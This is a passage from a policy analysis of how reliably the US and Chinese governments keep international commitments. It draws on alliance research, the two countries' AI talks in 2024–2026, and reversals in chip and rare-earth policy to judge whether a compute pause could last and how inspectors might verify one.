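Of the arrangements researchers have studied, nonaggression pacts most resemble a compute pause, since both are mutual promises not to do something each side remains able to do. By analogy with Li's results, fear of what an erratic leader might do with advanced AI could make an agreement more likely. If Washington and Beijing signed one, it would be evidence that each government wanted the other to be bound by it, but much weaker evidence that either planned to stay in it. The two kinds of agreement also differ in how quickly a breach is discovered. Saudi Arabia knew within hours that Iraq had invaded Kuwait, but if one government secretly resumed training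 larger models, the other might not find out for months.

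## Do agreements survive changes of leader and of mind?

Researchers can more easily study whether governments keep their agreements by looking at military alliances and international organisations, because a war clearly tests an alliance and a government has to announce that it is leaving an organisation. Both records provide a base rate for how often governments in general keep such promises. A partner can start from that rate and adjust it for the leader it faces.

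### Promises to fight

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for Norway's defence research institute, shows how much the rate at which states honour their alliances depends on the counting rules. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that states had honoured their alliances in only 27 percent of the cases where war tested them, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King put the figure at 23 percent. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that such studies had counted states as breaking promises they had never made. Many alliances oblige their members only to consult each other or stay neutral, and some cover only attacks by certain enemies or in certain places. When the three researchers compared each government's conduct with what its treaty required, they found that states had kept 74.5 percent of their commitments between 1816 and 1944.

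In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used much the same method, extended the period to 2003, and found that allies kept 50 percent of their promises. The rate for defence pacts alone was 41 percent, and it fell steeply after 1945. Storm's case counts imply that allies kept 36 of 59 defence promises before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards, or about 14 percent.

By this count the United States kept none of its defence promises after 1945, but the five American cases are unusual. Two come from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries and could not fight for one without fighting the other. Another is the 1958 crisis in which China shelled islands held by Taiwan. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, and the islands held out. This still counts as a broken promise, because an ally is recorded as joining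 a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. The treaty with Taiwan obliged the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution.

The alliances tested by war are also unrepresentative, because an alliance that deters every attacker never enters the data. Storm finds that wars tested only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) provide the newest estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, finding that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. They also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, particularly those with many members, but trace that drop to a few closely related cases.

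Two-thirds is a reasonable starting point, though an AI agreement would require a different kind of compliance. An ally has to make one very large sacrifice in a crisis, while a government under a compute cap has to stay within it every day for years. That is less demanding at any given moment, but it gives the government many more occasions to stop complying. Disputes like the one over 1958 would also arise under any AI agreement whose wording left the parties free to decide what they owed.

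### Leaving organisations

Membership of an international organisation is closer to a compute cap, because a government has to keep choosing it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched news reports for departures by 198 countries from 534 organisations. They found 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. Governments carried out about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of the governments that left came back.

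Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain these numbers by treating exit as a bargaining move. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for delivering mail between countries. He won better rates and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Countries are more likely to leave when they want different policies from the other members, and when their power is declining, because they will have less leverage later. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave. A partner that relies mainly on a leader's speeches will therefore expect too many exits.

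However, the low rate partly reflects how little most organisations demand. Few governments would bother to leave the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, whereas a compute cap would restrict an industry that the US and Chinese governments both regard as vital. A powerful country's departure can also lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states had followed by 2017. If the United States or China left an AI agreement with many members, the others would have an even stronger reason to leave, because the agreement would already have lost most of its benefit.

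### New leaders and new supporters

Neither base rate separates governments that kept the same leader from those that changed leaders. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied what happened to alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 when a new leader took over. Nondemocracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end when the new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one, as when a party of industrial workers replaces one of landowners. In democracies, such changes had no effect on whether alliances ended early.

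Iran's 1979 revolution is an extreme case of the pattern. The shah's supporters lost their power to clerics and their followers, and Iran left the Central Treaty Organization, a Western-backed alliance, that same year. A democratic leader usually can't change policy so completely. Winning an election takes a broad coalition, so the new government's voters overlap with the old one's, and legislators and officials who liked the old policy keep some of their power.

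Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They found that democracies were less likely than other states to fight for their allies. Control of a democracy alternates between groups that want different things, so the majority that made a promise may be out of power when the promise has to be kept. Voters can also influence the decision at that point, when they can see what keeping the promise would require.

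The two findings can be reconciled because they measure different things. Leeds and colleagues asked whether a government cancelled an alliance early, while Gartzke and Gleditsch asked whether it fought when called. A democracy could keep a treaty in place for fifty years and still not fight when war comes. Nieman and Gibler offer another explanation for such disagreements. Democracies look dependable because they tend to be in peaceful regions where nobody calls on their alliances. After accounting for how dangerous their surroundings are, they are about as reliable as other states.

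For AI, this research implies that Beijing should worry somewhat less about American elections than it probably does, and that Washington should worry more about what follows Xi. China has no scheduled date for a change of leader and no public heir. A successor might come from Xi's own circle and keep his commitments. But if the succession removed that circle from power, evidence from other nondemocracies suggests that agreements would be at risk, and American officials would have little warning.

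The reassuring finding about democracies comes from data that end in 2001. Mattes (2023), in *Book Talk*, still maintained that American foreign policy is more consistent than people generally assume. Leeds, discussing the same research in Rice University's *New Rice book*, acknowledged that Brexit and some of Trump's changes had worried many people. Leeds suggested that these "may be exceptions" but wondered whether polarisation would change the pattern. There have been more such exceptions since that interview.

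### The American record since 2017

| Agreement | Form in US law | Who took the US in | Who took it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | Unsigned political commitment | Obama, 2015 | Trump, May 2018 |
| INF Treaty | Treaty approved by the Senate | Reagan, 1987 | Trump, August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty approved by the Senate | George H. W. Bush, 1992 | Trump, November 2020 |
| Paris climate agreement | Executive agreement | Obama, 2016; Biden, February 2021 | Trump, November 2020 and January 2026 |
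| World Health Organization | Joint resolution of Congress | Truman, 1948 | Trump, January 2026 |

The Iran deal is the closest of these to an AI agreement, because it traded verified limits on a dangerous technology for benefits that the other side could take away. Iran accepted caps on how much uranium it could enrich and how far, and in return six powers and the European Union lifted sanctions. In March 2015, four months before the deal was completed, forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles.

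Trump had a stronger case for leaving the INF Treaty than for leaving the Iran deal. The treaty banned the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 Barack Obama's government accused Russia of violating it, and the NATO allies endorsed the accusation before the United States left. This exit is therefore weaker evidence than the Iranian one of how Trump would treat a partner that complies. He also left Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. There had been complaints about Russia under that treaty too, but most European members wanted to keep it, and a statute required Trump to give Congress earlier notice than he did.

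The Paris climate agreement is the clearest case of a commitment that changes with elections. Because of the agreement's waiting periods, the first American exit did not take effect until the day after the 2020 election. Biden began the return on his first day in office, so the absence lasted 107 days. Trump started the second exit on the first day of his second term, and it took effect a year later.

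In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. The list is less sweeping than it sounds, because it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. A few entries, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so there is nothing to withdraw from. But the list also includes the 1992 UN climate convention, a treaty that the Senate had approved and every president since had left in place, including Trump in his first term.

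### Successors and signers

Every exit in the table was by a president who had not made the commitment himself. A successor has no promise of his own to break, so he does not face the same audience costs, the domestic penalty for going back on one's word. Trump had campaigned against the Iran deal, so the penalty that might have kept Obama in it pushed Trump to leave.

A partner can at least see this kind of reversal coming, since opposition politicians say what they would cancel. Suppose each presidential election carries a 40 percent chance (an invented figure) of a winner who will abandon an AI agreement. A ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would then have about a 22 percent chance of surviving all three elections in its term, even if every president were perfectly steady.

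Leaders also abandon their own commitments. In February 2021 Vladimir Putin agreed to extend New START for five years, but two years later he suspended Russia's participation during the war in Ukraine. In September 2015 Xi said alongside Obama that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years China had reportedly put missiles there, which its officials called defensive. Trump signed a new trade agreement with Canada and Mexico in his first term and praised it highly. In March 2025 he put 25 percent tariffs on goods from both countries, citing drugs and migration, and two days later exempted goods that met the agreement's rules.

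None of the three leaders formally withdrew. Putin suspended his agreement, Trump invoked an emergency, and Xi had made a statement with no terms to withdraw from. A leader who signed an agreement has some reason to undermine it instead of leaving it, and a government watching for a withdrawal notice could miss the moment when compliance stops. A successor who won office by attacking the agreement, however, will want to withdraw as publicly as possible.

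### Who gets the bad reputation?

The damage from a broken promise ends when the leader leaves office if foreigners blame the leader, but passes to every later president if they blame the country. The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued that blaming the leader can make promises more credible. In their theory, a state that has been cheated refuses to cooperate with the leader responsible but resumes cooperation with the next one, which gives that leader's own people a reason to remove him.

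In the first section's example, mutual restraint is worth 3 a year and a race is worth 1. If A's leader cheats and B punishes A as a country, A's people get 1 a year whoever governs them. If B punishes only the leader, replacing him gains them an extra 2 a year. If removing him sets the public back by 1, as it might through an election, the gain makes up for that within a year. If it sets them back by 20, because they would have to face the secret police, making up for it takes ten years. Leaders who are easy to remove should therefore cheat less, and foreigners should trust them more.

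This mechanism does little to restrain a president who cannot run again, since voters need only wait for him to leave. It also depends on B being able to resume cooperation on the old terms. A new president can quickly cancel a tariff his predecessor imposed. But if his predecessor broke a compute cap and gained a year's lead, the new president inherits the models and the engineers who know how to build them, so B would be foolish to act as if the change of leader had undone the violation.

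In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth used an experiment to test whether people do blame leaders. In 2014, they asked 1,804 Americans about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. Some read that A had stood firm in earlier disputes, others that it had backed down. The researchers also varied whether A still had the same leader and whether that leader had complete or very little control over foreign policy. They then asked how likely A was to stand firm this time.

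A record of standing firm raised the average estimate from 35 to 80 percent, and most of that effect persisted after a change of leader. When the leader had complete control, a firm record added 28 points under a new leader and 51 under the same one. The leader's personal record accounted for about 24 points when he controlled policy and 16 when he hardly did. A second experiment, which described a confrontation between the United States and Iran in detail, found smaller leader effects of 11 and 5 points. Both the country and the leader therefore had reputations. The country's generally had the larger effect, and the leader's mattered more when he had more power.

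These experiments measured whether people expected a country to stand firm, and a reputation for keeping promises may work differently. The respondents were also ordinary Americans recruited online. Still, the logic is general because it depends on who makes the decisions. By that logic, Xi's record should follow him personally more than a typical American president's does. A president who centralises decisions about AI in the White House will likewise take more of the blame with him when he leaves, though perhaps not all of it. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* reports another experiment, in which a state's past reputation consistently affected how people judged its new leader.

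Iran treated the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal as an act of the United States, not just of one president. In talks during 2021 and 2022, it asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave a restored deal, and Biden's negotiators answered that they could not bind a successor. European opinion also suggests distrust of the country that extends beyond one president. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs, published in Lawfare, fewer than one in ten people in Britain, France and Germany were certain that the United States would defend them if they were attacked. They had even less confidence in it as the guarantor of European security over the next decade, which is longer than any president has left in office.

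Kelly (2025), in *My latest for Foreign Affairs*, expects allied governments to hedge against the United States eventually, even if the Democrats win in 2028. But he is surprised by how little they had hedged by late 2025, after worse treatment than in Trump's first term, and wonders whether they learned helplessness during decades under American protection. China does not depend on the United States in this way, so the allies' patience is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a broken promise on AI.

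### Waiting a leader out

Governments often deal with an unreliable counterpart by waiting for a successor. The other parties to the Paris agreement did this between 2017 and 2021, and it worked tolerably well. Most of them kept their own commitments, the agreement survived, and the United States rejoined. The extra emissions from those years did harm, but a later government can offset some of it by cutting faster.

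Iran also tried waiting. For a year after the American exit it stayed within the deal's limits while European governments looked for ways to preserve its trade, and then it gradually began to exceed them. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, a level suited to power stations, while weapons usually need about 90. In April 2021, the month Biden's government opened indirect talks on returning to the deal, Iran started enriching to 60 percent. By then its engineers had also learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and they would keep that knowledge even if the deal were restored. Biden was willing to return, but the old terms would no longer have limited Iran's nuclear program as much as they had in 2015.

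An AI agreement would break down more like the Iranian one, and probably faster. If one side resumed training larger models after a breakdown, the other would have to decide within months whether to follow, too soon to wait out a president's four-year term. If the defector really was ahead, each month of waiting would widen the gap. The same time pressure applies before an agreement is signed. Beijing might prefer to wait for a president it finds easier to believe, but limits negotiated in 2029 would apply to much more capable systems, and both countries would have more to give up.

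A long agreement also cannot be timed to avoid changes of leader. Gan's Plan A scenario runs from 2029 to 2040. Americans would elect a president in 2032 and again in 2036, before the pause was halfway through. Xi would turn 87 in 2040, so the agreement would probably have to outlast him as well.

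## How steady have US and Chinese commitments on AI been?

The United States and China have promised each other little on AI, and nothing so far that would slow either country's AI development. A history by Fudan University traces their talks on AI to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed to start them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

US and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this affirmation in mid-2026 as the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries.

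Nobody has reported a breach, though an outsider could hardly detect one. The promise also required little of the United States, which had already adopted the policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), argues that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each wanted to keep humans in control anyway. The statement's survival under a new president is therefore weak evidence about whether they would keep promises that required them to give something up.

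According to the Asia Society, the Geneva talks and the State Department post behind them both ended when the US presidency changed hands. Someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue told The Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the team "didn't seem particularly interested". The two governments had never set a date for a second round, so neither had to withdraw from anything.

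On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Revoking it broke no agreement with China, but the order could have given Chinese officials some reassurance that Washington could at least see what its own laboratories were building, and that reassurance was now gone. Still, the Commerce Department's AI testing institute continued under a new name, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that by July 2026 Trump had signed his own order setting up a framework for companies and the government to manage AI risks together.

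### The talks resume

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. The following month The Times reported a "surprise reversal" in Washington, where officials were now exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. Trump's government had changed its policy completely, but its reason was plain to everyone, and a steadier leader might have done the same.

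Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technology in either government's account of the meeting. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue, but it doesn't mention a protocol. So an AI agreement can be real even if the first Chinese account omits it, and an American official may announce more than China later confirms.

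American policy on access to AI models then changed twice within weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour the dialogue with China, call the episode a setback to stable AI governance in the United States.

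The next talks with China came in September, 28 months after Geneva. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them in advance as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal did not include chip export controls.

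Xi arrived at the White House four days later. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Trump posted that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development should always be under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the incident channel, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the substance of both the next day. The Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but it scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Both governments have backed these promises more clearly than any other AI promises of 2026.

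### A channel without thresholds

By early December there was still no public sign that the US and Chinese governments had agreed which incidents would require an alert, or which offices would send and receive one. The US and the Soviet Union were more precise when they agreed on their hotline in June 1963. Their memorandum specified a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the line was working ten weeks later. For an AI channel, defining a serious incident is harder than setting up the equipment, because neither the US nor China wants to reveal what its best models can do.

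Even a working channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry said it declined because the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere. China also suspended climate talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024, over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

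These precedents may apply to the AI talks too. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the earlier AI dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like the climate dialogues, while the American side treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If China still sees the talks that way, it could suspend them during a dispute over Taiwan, when both countries most need them. That is a serious weakness, but American officials can predict fairly well what would make China stop talking, and in Shenzhen Xi again warned Trump to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan.

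### Ten days in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments had agreed on an alert channel but only "expect" to exchange methods for testing models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he made no commitment to limit AI development. China had not made one either, and in September its foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow development of the most advanced models.

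Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips. The new measures would limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). They didn't breach the September agreement, which had never covered chip controls. That may also help explain why Trump and Xi could meet and embrace in Shenzhen three days later.

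Trump's public statements about AI rules varied during these weeks. In September he said he wanted to leave AI exactly as it was, but in a CBS interview released in early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. A president who accepts light rules but rejects any that might threaten the American lead could have made all three statements without contradicting himself. A Chinese negotiator would still have to guess which rules Trump would accept as guardrails and which he would reject as robust regulation, though he would almost certainly reject a compute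 cap.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xinhua's longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither report mentions the incident channel or a session of the November dialogue, and neither uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" or describes a rule that would amount to one.

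The two reports also omit the agreement that Bessent announced on American television the next day, that humans should be involved in major military decisions. China took five days to confirm the dialogue in May, so the omission from its first readout doesn't show that Bessent invented the agreement. The 2024 nuclear statement suggests that Beijing is willing to publish such a promise, and Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include it. But on 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. So far, the public knows its terms only from one side's description. If the two governments later disagreed about whether using an air-defence system that fires by itself broke the agreement, they would have no common text to consult.

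A much smaller promise gives some idea of how far to trust such descriptions. In September, according to Berkowitz, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Eight weeks later, in Yang and Wang's report, Trump used that term but Xi still said "artificial intelligence". The Chinese may have accepted the new name only for the dialogue's title, or the White House may have overstated what they accepted. The name matters little, but a threshold for reporting accidents could be misunderstood in the same way.

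In Shenzhen, Trump reassured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But that assurance depends on both men staying in office, and Trump must leave in January 2029. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told reporters that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News). The action plan could serve that purpose if it gives officials duties that continue when the leaders are no longer friends.

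### American chip sales

The AI promises are too new and too loose to show whether either government keeps its word when doing so is against its interests. Chip export policy has a longer record, and a US president can largely set it without Congress. When Trump returned to office, Nvidia could legally sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with Biden's export rules.

| Date | US decision | China's access |
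|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Tells Nvidia that it will grant H20 licences | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces sales of the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Adds curbs, including on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | Tighter |

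This is at least four changes of direction in nineteen months. If changes came at random at that rate, a given policy would have about a 66 percent chance of lasting two months and an 8 percent chance of lasting a year. The estimate is rough because it rests on four events, three of which fell within five months of a tariff war. The terms also changed. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and in December Trump set the government's share at 25 percent for the H200.

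The administration describes most of these changes as bargaining. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the return of the H20 to a deal under which China would release rare-earth magnets that American factories needed. He also argued that selling China a second-rate chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The government suspended the subsidiaries rule as part of a trade truce, and Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists a delay until 10 November 2026 among the agreed terms. On this account, the United States tightened controls to have something to trade, then loosened them in exchange for Chinese concessions.

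Some of the record supports that account. AsiaOne reported Bessent saying in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". Trump had raised the limit to that level in December 2025, and it had not changed eleven months later. Bessent also played down his differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions and said that all officials were committed to following the president's instructions. If so, the policy can change as soon as the president changes his instructions.

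Bargaining makes the reversals easier to predict, but it creates another problem for an AI agreement. US officials had justified the chip controls as protection for national security. If a president will relax such controls in return for magnets, Beijing has reason to expect that he would also bargain with a compute cap, perhaps by threatening to leave it whenever he wanted China to buy more soybeans. China might agree to buy more the first time, but by the third time it would probably be preparing for the cap to end.

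### Rare earths and quiet instructions

China has also reversed course repeatedly on its export controls for rare earths. These metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of them. It eased supplies after talks in June, announced far wider controls in October and suspended the October measures in November. China therefore changed direction three times in seven months, as often as the United States did on chips over the same period. Chinese officials called the controls a lawful way to protect national security, and American officials describe US controls the same way.

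The two governments influenced each other's reversals. China announced its October controls ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries. An earlier truce, reached in Geneva in May 2025, was in trouble within three weeks. Trump accused China of violating it by holding back rare earths, and China accused the United States of undermining it with new measures on chips. Both accusations concerned real actions, but the truce was worded too vaguely to tell who had broken it.

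The November 2025 deal has a similar weakness. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China announced only a one-year suspension of the October controls and left the April licensing system in place. By May 2026 the White House was saying only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages (Financial News, 2026). In September it said that the two sides were still working on the problem. Either China did less than it had promised or the White House overstated the promise. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity may help leaders leave a summit on good terms, but it would be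 dangerous in an agreement on AI incidents.

Chinese reversals on chips are harder to follow. Beijing had long complained about American controls, but about two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip. Officials then reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and in September the regulator reportedly told large firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 customs officers were reportedly turning the H200 away, but later that month Beijing reportedly approved some purchases. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips.

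Much of that history rests on unconfirmed reports, because Chinese officials often give companies instructions in meetings or by telephone and publish nothing. American reversals usually appear in a presidential post, a published rule or a company's report to its investors. In a hypothetical case where each government reversed itself eight times, and outsiders saw every American reversal but only a quarter of the Chinese ones, they would count eight against two and wrongly conclude that the United States was four times as erratic. Counting visible reversals is therefore a poor way to compare the two governments.

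This doesn't show that China is as changeable as the United States. Its reversals on rare earths mostly followed American moves, and its reluctance to buy Nvidia's chips fits its long-standing aim of relying on its own chips. Xi used almost the same words about human control in September and November 2026, while Trump's position changed. But Xi gives up nothing by repeating a general principle. American officials have better evidence that China is steady in what it publishes than in what it does, and a compute cap would depend on what it does.

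### Restraint, talk or a treaty

Observers disagree about what the two governments should attempt next. MacCarthy and Schonander would build on the 2024 nuclear statement. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which each government shares its methods for managing AI risks and then acts for its own reasons. If a programme of safety tests costs a country 2 units a year and saves it an average of 5 in accidents at home (invented numbers again), the country gains 3 whether or not its rival runs the tests. It therefore doesn't need an agreement that an erratic foreign leader could break.

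For the same reason, parallel action can't produce a pause. In the first section's example, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither would stop on its own. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit. They don't want the dialogue to aim for a treaty or even shared norms, and would consider red lines only after the two sides had built some trust. Parallel restraint also lasts only as long as each leader thinks it worthwhile. The United States adopted the restraints in Biden's AI order for its own reasons, and they ended the day a president who disagreed with them took office.

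The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also wants the two countries to talk but warns more strongly against signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties. Five powers limited their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. By the time Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the others had spent years designing their navies around those limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest germ-weapon programmes in history.

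The naval case is weaker than it looks. The treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, so Japan remained bound until the end of 1936. In 1934 the US Navy was still below its treaty limits, and Congress passed a law that year allowing it to build up to them. This suggests that tight budgets had limited American shipbuilding more than the treaty had. The biological case is stronger, but that convention had no inspectors, so it is mainly evidence against agreements that nobody can check. R Street believes AI would be just as hard to check, because AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. Supporters of a compute cap disagree, since inspectors can count chips.

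Some proposals would set binding limits, including a 2025 draft treaty that would cap training runs. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants narrower agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The argument for such limits is that parallel restraint and conversation do not limit the race itself. The objection is that both governments repeatedly reversed themselves in 2025 on matters they considered vital.

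However, some of the two governments' promises have held up better than others. The tariff truce had stated rates and an end date, and in September 2026 the leaders extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. The promises on rare earths were vague and have led to a year of argument. Precise terms may have helped the truce last, but so did each side's ability to raise its tariffs again within days. A country that had fallen behind in AI could not respond so quickly. The record on chips also gives a partner little reason to rely on a promise lasting much longer than two months, which is far too short for a compute pause.

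Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. They could also take useful steps on AI there without limiting any models. China could publish the understanding on military decisions in its own words. The two governments could name the offices that will run the incident channel. They could also agree on one example of an incident that must be reported within a set number of hours, so that a government that didn't report such an incident would clearly be breaking its promise.

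## Can verification protect a compute pause from sudden exit?

Inspectors can confirm that a country is keeping a compute pause today, but they can't confirm that its leader will still want the pause next month. The volatile leader in the earlier model had about a 16 percent chance of breaking a promise in any quarter. Perfect inspections would lower that chance only if the leader had been hoping to cheat in secret, because a leader who quits openly on impulse isn't trying to avoid detection.

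Verification can still help the partner by giving early warning and by supporting chip limits that lengthen breakout time, which is the time between deciding to break a limit and obtaining what the limit was meant to prevent. Early warning helps little if breakout time is short. In one example from Gan's model, a rival that secretly resumes development needs 8.6 months to catch up, but inspectors take ten months to notice, so the warning comes too late.

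### How inspectors would check a pause

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors checking a pause have two separate jobs: confirming that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and confirming that nobody is hiding other large ones.

Both jobs start with a register of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, sets out terms for one. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into a declared facility and list the chips' types, quantities, locations and serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working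 until inspectors certified its destruction, so that no country could write off chips and then secretly repair them. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since MIRI's own timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, though MIRI expects those with more than 10,000 H100s to be monitored on the first day.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms supply the specialised memory. China's growing chip industry will make tracking harder.

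Inspectors could start visiting declared sites immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Remote video inspection of data centres is also relatively established, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

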